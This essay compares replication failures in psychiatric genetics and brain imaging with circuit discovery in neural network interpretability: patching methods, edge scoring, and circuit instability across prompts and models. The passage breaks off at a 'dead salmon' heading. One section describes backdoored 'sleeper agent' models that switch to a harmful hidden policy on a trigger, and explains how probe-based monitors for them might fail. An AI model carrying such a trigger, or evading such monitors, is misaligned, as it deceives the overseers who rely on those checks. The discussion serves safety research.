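# What failed replications in genetics and brain imaging teach about interpreting neural networks

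## Candidate genes, brain scans and neural network circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the activity inside it. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms it produces, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand those mechanisms. One reason to study them is safety. If researchers could find the parts of a model that carry out deception, for example, they could monitor or alter those parts. Much of the work aims to find a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour.

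The search for circuits in neural networks resembles two older searches. In the 1990s and 2000s, geneticists looked for the genes behind psychiatric disorders and personality traits, while neuroscientists used brain scanners to look for the regions behind functions such as memory and emotion. Researchers in both fields tested many small parts of a complicated system, kept those that passed a threshold, and used them to explain how the system works. Many of the published findings were false. Because the reasons are now fairly well understood, studying these failures can help identify errors that interpretability researchers may be repeating.

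### What the older studies measure

Unrelated people differ at about one in every thousand positions in their DNA. Geneticists call a position where people carry different chemical letters a variant, and they call each version an allele. A candidate-gene study tests whether variants in one gene, chosen in advance for its supposed biology, are associated with a trait. For example, antidepressants act on serotonin, so a gene involved in transporting serotonin becomes a candidate for depression. In the simplest design, which *Genetic Pathways to Insomnia* sets out, researchers check whether one allele is more common among people who have a disorder (cases) than among people who do not (controls).

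Chance alone will nearly always produce some difference between the groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the variant has nothing to do with the disorder. Many fields treat p < 0.05 as significant. At that threshold, about one in twenty tests of an irrelevant variant will give a false positive, which is a significant result where there is no real effect. The probability that a given finding is false is different from the p-value, because it also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. A replication repeats the test on new data to see whether the effect appears again.

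A small study of chronic fatigue syndrome compared 40 patients with 42 controls on nine variants in *NR3C1*, the gene for a receptor that responds to the stress hormone cortisol, and four of the nine passed p < 0.05. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* later reported p-values of 0.96, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.97 for the same four variants in the UK Biobank, a very large health database, which is no sign of an association. The Biobank relies on participants' own reports of the illness, so some misdiagnosed people may have obscured a real difference. Still, an effect big enough to show up in 82 people should have left some trace. The four original hits are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to inherit the variants within a gene as a block, and one unlucky sample of patients can push several past the threshold together.

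Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through a signal that depends on oxygen in the blood. When a patch of brain tissue becomes active, fresh blood flows in over the next few seconds. Oxygen-rich blood disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than oxygen-poor blood does, so the image brightens slightly. Software divides the brain image into tens of thousands of voxels, small volumes that are usually a few millimetres across and contain a great many neurons each. In a typical study, volunteers alternate between two conditions, such as viewing faces and viewing houses, and the researchers test each voxel separately for a difference in signal. The coloured areas on a published brain map are the voxels where the test found a difference.

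Geneticists and brain imaging researchers both changed their methods after findings failed to replicate. According to *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences*, candidate-gene research had suffered from small samples, unnoticed differences in ancestry between cases and controls, and selective reporting of positive results. Geneticists largely abandoned their candidate genes, including the much-studied ones for depression, in favour of genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test variants across the whole genome and use a significance threshold strict enough for about a million tests. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* describes how these studies traced psychiatric disorders to thousands of common variants, each with a small effect. Imaging researchers adopted stricter statistical corrections, prompted in part by a scan that appeared to show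 brain activity in a dead salmon.

### How a transformer passes information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which successive layers update. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of their contents. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately.

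Each component adds to the stream without overwriting it. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the stream after any layer as the sum of the token's initial representation and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

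Because the stream is a sum, a component can read the output of any earlier component. Each such connection is an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) puts the number of edges at 32,491. A head has three separate inputs. The query and the key set the attention weights, and the value supplies the content to copy. Each input can come from the initial token representations and from all 13 components of every earlier layer, which makes 31,320 edges into heads. The MLPs, which can also take input from the heads in their own layer, account for another 1,014 edges, and the final output accounts for the remaining 157.

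### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI), using prompts such as "When Anna and Paul got to the park, Paul handed the ball to", where the sensible next word is "Anna". They generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to making the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

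To find out which components are responsible, researchers need a second prompt that removes only the clue, which here is the repeated name. Hanna and colleagues change the second "Paul" to a third name, such as "Claire", after which "Anna" and "Paul" are about equally likely. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names throughout. Such prompts are easy to write for a task built on templates but, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), much harder to write for natural text or for behaviour that unfolds over several steps. This limits which behaviours researchers can study this way.

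With the two prompts in hand, the researcher can carry out activation patching, which Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every component.
2. In the altered run, the model processes the altered prompt, and the researcher stores those outputs too.
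3. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component with its value from the altered run. Everything downstream then recomputes as usual.

If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 2 in the patched run, the component must have been carrying information that the model needs for the task. If the difference stays at 3.5, the component is either irrelevant or replaceable. Researchers can also do the reverse and put a clean value into the altered run, which tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour.

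Wang and colleagues refined the procedure to replace a head's output only along direct routes to a chosen destination, and worked backwards from the model's output. Replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 cut the logit difference sharply. These heads gave most of their attention to the right name, and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to, so the team called them name movers. The team then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that direct the name movers away from the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of its heads work against the right answer, and the team could only speculate about why.

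Wang and colleagues tested the account by keeping the 26 heads and ablating every other head, replacing its activity with its average over the three-name prompts. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance. This percentage measures faithfulness, meaning how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when run without the rest of the network.

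To their credit, the team also ran checks that went less smoothly. When they disabled all the name movers at once, performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over their role. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the two degraded alike when the heads were chosen at random. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads that opened a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the whole effect, so the circuit is missing something. A smaller circuit, without the replacement heads or the two contrary ones, was about as faithful as the full circuit.

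The best evidence for the circuit is a confirmed prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when a prompt repeats *both* names. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the right name a second time, and the model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence mentioned the other name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it used new data and could have contradicted their account.

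### Scoring every edge

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching stage. It starts with the full network and works back from the output, patching one edge at a time and measuring how much further the model's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra movement is below a threshold set by the researcher, ACDC deletes the edge. The remaining edges are the circuit. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results depend heavily on the choice of metric and altered prompts, and that the hand-made circuits they used to check ACDC probably contain mistakes.

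ACDC needs a separate run for each edge. *Edge attribution patching*, the subject of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass:

score of an edge ≈ (z′ − z) · g

Here z is the signal that the edge carries on the clean prompt, z′ is the signal on the altered prompt, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as the receiving component's input changes. The estimate assumes that this rate is constant from z to z′. If the rate is near zero at the clean prompt but large closer to the altered one, an important edge gets a score near zero. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and either keeps a chosen number of the highest or builds a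 connected circuit from them step by step.

To measure the faithfulness of the result, Hanna and colleagues run the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the altered prompt. They then put the score on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on clean prompts, and b′ its performance on altered ones. If the full model scores 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on altered ones, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8. The team looked for circuits that used 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of performance. On IOI, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. The shortcut is not a harmless one, at least on this task.

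### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but researchers have to intervene, for instance by patching, to establish that the network uses it.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to reconstruct a network's activity accurately from a large learned set of "features", with only a few active at once. Researchers then name each feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can build circuits from features instead of whole heads. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no causal role or may be illusory.

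### How the parts correspond

| | Candidate-gene study | fMRI study | Circuit discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | Gene variant | Voxel | Edge |
| How many | Often a handful | Tens of thousands | 32,491 in GPT-2 small |
| Sample | People | People, scanned repeatedly | Prompts |
| Measurement | Difference in allele frequency | Difference in blood-oxygen signal | Change in output after patching |
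| Rule for keeping it | p-value below a threshold | p-value below a threshold | Effect above a threshold, or a place among the top scores |

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, give the last column a formal basis. The effect of patching an edge varies from one pair of prompts to the next, so an edge's importance for a task is an average over all the prompts that could pose the task. Researchers estimate that average from a finite sample of prompts, as a geneticist estimates an allele frequency from a finite number of people. They then apply a selection rule to thousands of these noisy estimates to choose which edges to include in the circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, scored all 32,491 edges on 200 IOI prompts, or about 160 edges for every prompt. Méloux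 and colleagues add that circuit researchers seldom report how uncertain their estimates are.

Circuit research only partly resembles candidate-gene work. A sweep over every edge looks more like a GWAS. However, GWAS thresholds are based on how often chance alone would produce a hit, whereas circuit researchers usually choose a threshold that gives a small, faithful circuit. The resemblance to candidate-gene work is clearer in how researchers choose behaviours with obvious solutions and assign each component a plausible role. The samples also differ, since a thousand prompts from 15 templates may well vary less than a thousand volunteers.

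Other differences favour the interpretability researcher. Patching lets researchers intervene on the network, while a geneticist comparing cases with controls can only observe. Anyone with a copy of the network can rerun the experiment, and new prompts take almost no effort to produce. Sharkey and colleagues describe this degree of access and control as impossible in biological systems. Researchers can usually add prompts when a sample is too small, whereas a clinic may be unable to recruit more patients.

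Errors in a circuit for choosing names do little harm, but errors matter more in a circuit-level safety claim, which is a statement about a model's safety that rests on what researchers found, or did not find, in its internal mechanisms. Such claims need not involve a full circuit. One example that Barez and colleagues discuss relies on a probe. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until the prompt contains a trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2024, and then follow a harmful hidden policy. They took the model's average internal activity on prompts where the answer to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes, subtracted the average for no, and used the difference as a detector. When given a random triggered input and a random untriggered one, the detector scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time,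 although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

A monitor of this kind might not expose every deceptive model. Barez and colleagues consider probes useful for detection, but they list evaluating a model's alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses of probing results. In the sleeper-agent experiments, researchers had planted the bad behaviour themselves and could check every answer. If the bad behaviour had arisen unplanned in training, they would have only the detector's score, and a reassuring score might result from the same errors that produced so many candidate genes.

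## Low prior odds and small samples

When true hypotheses are rare among those tested, most significant findings can be false. Suppose geneticists test a thousand variants that affect depression and a million that do not, with a threshold of p < 0.05. Even if they detect 800 of the thousand, about 50,000 irrelevant variants will also pass the threshold, so fewer than one in sixty of their findings will be true.

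### The share of positive findings that are true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, put this reasoning into a formula with three ingredients:

- R, the prior odds, is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, before anyone sees the data.
- Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that is really there.
- α is the significance threshold, which is also the probability that a test of a false hypothesis comes out positive.

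For every false hypothesis that researchers test, they test R true ones. On average the true ones yield power × R positive results, and the false one yields α. So:

share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

The share is above one half only if power × R is larger than α. With R at 1/1000, as in the example above, the formula gives:

| Power | α | True positives (of 1,000) | False positives (of 1,000,000) | Share true |
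|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 800 | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 800 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is the usual one for a GWAS. It is 0.05 divided by a million tests.

A stricter threshold reduces power, and only a larger sample can restore it. A test compares the estimated effect with its standard error, the typical amount the estimate would vary from one sample to the next. To pass at 0.05, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and to pass at 5 × 10⁻⁸ it must lie at least 5.45 away. For 80% power, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, which puts it 2.80 standard errors from zero for the looser test and 6.29 for the stricter one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the stricter test needs (6.29 / 2.80)², or about five, times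 as many people. If researchers tighten the threshold without recruiting more people, power drops from 80% to about 0.4%. Nearly everything they reported would then be true, but they would find only about four of the thousand real variants.

In *The Genetics of Major Depression*, Flint and Kendler (2014) reviewed nine early genome-wide association studies of depression, the largest with 9,240 patients, and found no robust association in any of them. They attributed this to low statistical power.

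Replication can raise the odds that a hypothesis is true as much as a strict threshold can. Each positive result multiplies those odds by power / α. With 80% power and α = 0.05, that factor is 16, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become 16 to 1,000 after one positive study, about 1 to 4 after two and about 4 to 1 after three. With 10% power the factor is only 2, and three positive studies in a row leave the odds at 8 to 1,000. These figures assume that the studies are independent and that researchers report negative results too. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links tested in three or more studies, six replicated consistently.

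Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response to Ioannidis also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they call his proof partly circular, because its model severely limits how much evidence any study can supply. With α fixed at 0.05, a result of p = 10⁻⁹ counts as no stronger evidence than one of p = 0.04. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply with the same title, answered that the equations work with any value of α, and that the probability of a finding being true in his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the type of study. Goodman and Greenland's objection is fair against a claim about medicine in general, but it matters much less for findings with p-values close to 0.05, such as the most famous candidate-gene result.

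Another difficulty is that the formula sorts hypotheses into true and false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out. Thousands of variants probably contribute to depression, and about 18,000 genes are active in the brain. Flint and Kendler therefore say it would not be surprising if some of the candidate genes did have an effect, though one far smaller than anybody had proposed. The prior odds were very low if "true" means "about as large as the study reported", but they may not have been low at all if it means "not exactly zero".

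### The serotonin transporter and depression

The serotonin transporter is a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Its gene has a stretch called 5-HTTLPR with a short and a long version, and the short one makes the gene less active. Early attempts to link the short version directly to depression gave inconsistent results. Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003) proposed in *Influence of life stress on depression* that the short version affects depression only in people under stress, which would be a gene-environment interaction.

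The study used data from 1,037 people from Dunedin, New Zealand, whom researchers had followed since early childhood. For 847 of them, the team had the genotype, a count of stressful events such as job loss or illness between the ages of 21 and 26, and an assessment of depression at 26. Among people with four or more stressful events, 33% of those with at least one short allele had been depressed in the past year, compared with 17% of those with two long alleles. The gene had no clear effect on its own.

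Experiments on mice and monkeys gave good reason to take this finding seriously, as did brain scans of people looking at frightening images. The team also checked whether events after age 21 "predicted" depression at 18 or 21, which would have suggested that people prone to depression simply experience more stressful events, and found no such pattern. But only 29 people had two long alleles and four or more events, so the 17% in the headline comparison amounts to about five cases. The p-values for the main interaction tests lay between 0.01 and 0.06, and the tests do not count as separate confirmations because they used overlapping measures on the same people. Caspi and colleagues said that someone needed to replicate the result before clinical uses were discussed.

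By July 2018 other papers had cited theirs more than 8,000 times. Attempts to pool the follow-up studies gave contradictory results. Munafò and colleagues combined five studies and found no interaction, according to *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*. Risch, Merikangas and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies with 14,250 participants. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), they found a strong link between stressful events and depression but no added risk from the short allele. In 2014 Sharpley and colleagues combined 81 studies and got p = 9 × 10⁻⁷ in favour of the interaction. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of such reviews, notes that they pooled p-values and gave no odds ratio, so their result doesn't measure the size of the effect. In 2018 Bleys and colleagues used 51 studies to estimate an odds ratio of 1.18, where 1 would mean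 no interaction.

In the same year, *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (Culverhouse and colleagues, 2018) analyzed the original data from each participating group, 38,802 people in all, following a preregistered plan. The main estimate was an odds ratio of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21). Culverhouse and colleagues concluded that any interaction must be modest and visible only in limited situations. It makes sense to trust this result over the positive ones, because pooling published findings also pools any selection in what was published.

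Researchers kept the hypothesis by narrowing it. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a later meta-analysis of 22 studies, reports the interaction for chronic stress but not for acute stress. Each restriction leaves fewer participants whose data can test the claim. Researchers still study candidate genes for depression, and *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (Chmiel and Kopańska, 2026) describes mixed results that typically appear only in specific contexts.

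In 2019, Border and colleagues ran the most thorough test. They searched the literature for every gene that at least ten studies had linked to depression between 1991 and 2016, and found 18. For 16 of these, most studies had focused on one variant. The team registered its main analyses in advance and tested those variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using eight measures of depression and five measures of hardship, including childhood abuse and poverty. They set a lenient significance threshold of 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003, to reduce the chance of missing a real effect.

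One variant, in the gene *COMT*, passed that threshold on one measure of depression. Each copy of the relevant allele changed the severity score by less than 2%, and reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 100,000 people. None of the interactions passed. The interaction between the short serotonin transporter allele and childhood trauma had an odds ratio of 0.988 and a p-value of 0.914. Childhood trauma alone raised the odds of depression by 66%, so the data were good enough to detect a real cause.

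The team also compared the 18 genes, as a set, with all other genes, and found them no more strongly associated with depression. Theories about serotonin and stress hormones had given researchers confidence in these candidates, but choosing genes this way had not raised R in the formula above what a random draw from the genome would give. A possible exception is *DRD2*, a dopamine receptor gene, which was associated with depression in one of the two large datasets but not the other.

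Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression crudely and so miss real effects. Border and colleagues tested this by simulating an effect large enough that a study of 1,000 people would have an even chance of detecting it. Their own sample would almost certainly have detected it, even if half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports had been assigned at random. They also tested 16 variants that a GWAS had already identified. Only three replicated, about as many as expected, because the median power to detect them was 14% even with some 115,000 people. Failure to replicate in a sample of this size is therefore strong evidence against the large effects that candidate-gene researchers had reported, but only weak evidence against tiny ones.

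Larger studies have since found many genetic variants associated with depression. In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium published a GWAS of 688,808 people with depression and more than four million controls, and reported 697 associations at 635 places in the genome. The individual effects were much smaller than the early studies could detect.

### How small studies exaggerate

The strongest single signal in the GWAS that Border and colleagues used had an odds ratio of 1.044, meaning that each copy of the allele raises the odds of depression by 4.4%. They calculate that detecting it with 80% power at p < 0.05 takes about 34,100 people, half of them with depression. At the GWAS threshold, it would take around 172,000. The median sample size in a review of 103 candidate gene-environment studies from 2000 to 2009 was 345.

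If a study of 345 people looks for an effect of that size, half of them have depression, and the two alleles are equally common, the standard error of its estimate of the logarithm of the odds ratio is about 0.15. The true value is 0.043. The study's power is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result if the variant did nothing. An estimate in the right direction has to be at least 0.30 to reach significance, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.35, so it overstates the real effect at least sevenfold. About one significant result in five would point the wrong way and make the risk allele look protective.

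This is sometimes called the winner's curse, and it can happen without misconduct. A small study can detect a small effect only when chance inflates the estimate, so the studies that succeed overestimate the effect. The problem is worse for studies of interactions, because detecting an interaction usually takes a larger sample than detecting a simple effect of the same size. Even so, 65% of the 103 studies reported positive results, far more than their statistical power can explain.

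One depression GWAS compared 353 patients with 366 controls and found a variant near the gene *SLC6A15* with an odds ratio of 2.84. The estimate fell to 1.32 in a follow-up sample with more than ten times as many patients. No other depression GWAS detected the variant, and Flint and Kendler think it is probably a false positive. They make a similar argument about candidate genes. The effects that were significant in meta-analyses had an average odds ratio of 1.35, but the largest GWAS of the time detected none of them, even though it had about 90% power to detect any odds ratio above 1.2.

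### Small samples in brain imaging

In 2013 Button and colleagues estimated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, taking the pooled result of each study's meta-analysis as the true effect. Median power was 21%, and it was 8% for 461 studies of brain volume in psychiatric conditions. At 21% power and α = 0.05, most positive findings are true only if the prior odds, R, are above roughly 1/4.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examines studies that train a classifier to predict something from a brain scan, such as what a volunteer was viewing or whether a patient has schizophrenia. Researchers usually train the classifier on part of their data and test it on the rest. The median sample size across 642 studies was 89. With 100 observations, the measured accuracy has about a 5% chance of being at least 10 percentage points too high and the same chance of being at least 10 points too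 low. Much of this error is unavoidable, because testing a classifier that is right 75% of the time on 100 independent cases already gives a margin of 7 points either way.

Reported accuracy also tended to fall as samples grew. Exaggerated results and selective publication would produce that pattern, although Varoquaux adds that larger studies may simply include more varied patients and scanners. The counting argument also applies to a probe, since a probe is a classifier. A probe that scores 75% on 100 statements could easily score 70% or 80% on the next hundred.

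In 2022, Marek and colleagues argued for much larger samples in studies of brain-wide associations, which are correlations across people between a feature of the brain and a trait such as cognitive ability. In data from about 50,000 people, only the strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes over 2,000 people. With 25 people, a common sample size in the field, chance can shift a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction.

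Several researchers replied that there are remedies besides scanning more people. Gratton, Nelson and Gordon argued that a team can also make the effect larger relative to the noise, by collecting hours of data from each person or by choosing a task that brings out the difference of interest. Spisak, Bingel and Wager reported that, for some traits, models that combine many brain measures can replicate with a few hundred people. Marek and colleagues were also studying differences *between* people. When a volunteer alternates between looking at faces and houses, the change within their brain can be large, and a handful of well-scanned volunteers may be enough to show it.

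### Noise in edge scores

Circuit discovery looks more like the experiment with faces and houses than like a search for genes. The researcher intervenes on a single system and measures the changes, which are often large.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small varies across prompts, on the name task and on the task of completing a range of years. When they computed the effects exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, which approximates the effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that the approximation adds noise of its own.

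Such variation is small by the standards of genetics. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, about ten prompts are enough to show that the effect is not zero, with 80% power at the GWAS threshold. If the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean, it takes about 90 prompts. The same test for the strongest depression variant required 172,000 people. The kind of low power that ruined candidate-gene research is therefore not a serious problem for testing whether a circuit's main edges have any effect on this kind of prompt.

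The harder question in building a circuit is whether each edge's effect is large enough to include. Most edges probably have *some* effect, just as many genes may have some influence on depression, so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. If an edge's true importance is 10% above the cut-off, and the standard deviation across 100 prompts is half the mean, the researcher will include the edge about 97% of the time. If the standard deviation is one and a half times the mean, that falls to about 73%, and two such edges will both be included only about half the time.

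Prior odds matter here too, because few of a model's edges belong to any given circuit. On the task of completing years, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. If those 68 were exactly the edges in the circuit, R would be about 1/480. A method that found all 68 but also wrongly included one in a thousand of the remaining edges would add about 32 false ones, which would make up nearly a third of the resulting circuit.

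### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits change when the prompts change. One of their methods was the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty from a single sample. They made 100 new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing prompts at random from the original and putting each one back before drawing the next. In each new dataset, some prompts appear more than once, and about 37% of the original prompts do not appear at all. They ran the full discovery procedure on each of these datasets, on fresh datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts.

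The team compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The mean was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on fresh datasets and 0.799 with paraphrases. Two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at an index of 0.561 and about 88 at 0.790. All three means are below the 0.8 that the team tentatively suggests as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

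These averages cover very different cases. Besides GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model from Meta, and a version of it trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Choosing the right name | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Choosing the right name | 0.39 | 0.86 |
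| Llama-3.2-1B | Completing years | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Choosing the right name | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Completing years | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 |

For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, every run produced the same circuit. The Llama models' circuits varied more between runs on every task. Some of this gap may come from circuit size, since many circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had fewer than ten edges. If two seven-edge circuits differ in just one edge each, their Jaccard index is 0.75. The index also counts every edge equally, so it may fall when only minor edges change and the core stays the same, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

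The bootstrap does worse than fresh data, which is surprising because bootstrap datasets all draw on the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues say only that the bootstrap mimics a limited sample and that the mechanism seems sturdier when the wording changes. Repeated prompts are part of the explanation, since an unusual prompt that appears three times counts three times in the average. But they cannot explain all of it, because for a simple average, this repetition is how the bootstrap is supposed to reproduce the variation that fresh samples of the same size would show.

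At least two other explanations are possible. First, a program that writes prompts from templates may spread them evenly over templates, names or years, so that fresh datasets closely resemble one another. Drawing at random from a dataset upsets that balance. Second, the original and fresh datasets may differ in size or content. The error rates are some evidence for this second explanation. On the name task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model 66% of the time, against 15% for circuits from fresh datasets, and resampling the same prompts should not quadruple the error. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched datasets, the 0.561 is stronger evidence that circuits can be unstable than of how unstable they usually are.

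### Prompts, templates, seeds and models

A thousand prompts can be a large sample or a very small one, depending on what the researcher wants to generalise to. Adding prompts from the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues wrote gives a more precise answer about prompts from those templates, but for a claim about how the model picks out names in English, the templates are themselves a sample of only 15.

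The arithmetic is the same as for a brain scanner. Scanning 15 volunteers for ten hours each reveals a lot about those 15 people and much less about everyone else. Suppose that an edge's effect varies between templates as well as within them, and that a share s of the total variance lies between templates. With T templates and n prompts, the data are worth as much as this number of fully independent prompts:

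effective sample = 1 / (s/T + (1 − s)/n)

If s is one half, 1,000 prompts from 15 templates are worth about 30 independent prompts, and so are 100,000 prompts from the same templates. Only adding new templates would raise that number meaningfully. One half may not be typical, but researchers could easily estimate s from data they already have by comparing edge scores across templates.

Sample size depends on the number of models as well as the number of prompts. Training starts from random weights, so different random seeds produce different trained networks. A claim such as "language models choose names by detecting repetition" is about many networks, so a study of one network has a sample of one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model should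 hold in another. One difficulty is defining what it means for two models to have the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same job in two separately trained networks. Trott suggests comparing other properties of circuits, such as what they do, when they form in training, how deep in the network they lie and how they connect to other parts.

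Trott tested this on a very simple component, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token. The study used Pythia, a family of open models made for this kind of research, with nine seeds in each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott measured every head at 16 points during training. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or some two billion tokens. Across seeds of the same size, the curves showing how this attention developed had an average correlation of 0.99. Larger models formed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their location varied even more between models of different sizes.

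This gives some support to claims about what develops and when, but it suggests that a map of one network may not apply to another. The test was also close to the easiest possible. Attending to the previous token is useful to almost any language model, all the networks came from one family and had the same training data, and Trott identified the heads by where they attend without testing what they contribute to the output. A circuit with 26 heads in seven classes could differ between networks in many more ways.

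Most circuit studies have nothing comparable, because they examine one model or a few. This is partly because developers seldom release several seeds of the same model, and training a large model again just to check a circuit would be very expensive. Interpretability researchers can add prompts cheaply, but adding a trained network can cost more than adding a patient to a study. Trott points out that the public models are also not a representative sample, since companies built most of them for commercial reasons.

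For some purposes a sample of one is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a particular deployed model is safe can study an exact copy of it and does not need to generalise to other seeds. Trott considers a related objection, that automated methods will soon make it quick to look for circuits in each new model, and replies that a theory of which models resemble each other would still be worth having. The objection has some force, but it assumes that people will repeat the search. Companies keep training their models and releasing new versions, and a circuit found in last month's version is evidence about this month's only if we know something about how much circuits change between versions.

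## Multiple comparisons and the choice of null model

The multiple comparisons problem is that a researcher who tests thousands of voxels or edges will find some that pass by chance, however good the sample. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold, but to set one, the researcher has to know what chance produces. That knowledge comes from a null model, which is a system or dataset known to lack the claimed effect, such as the dead salmon used in the best-known example from brain imaging.

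### The dead salmon

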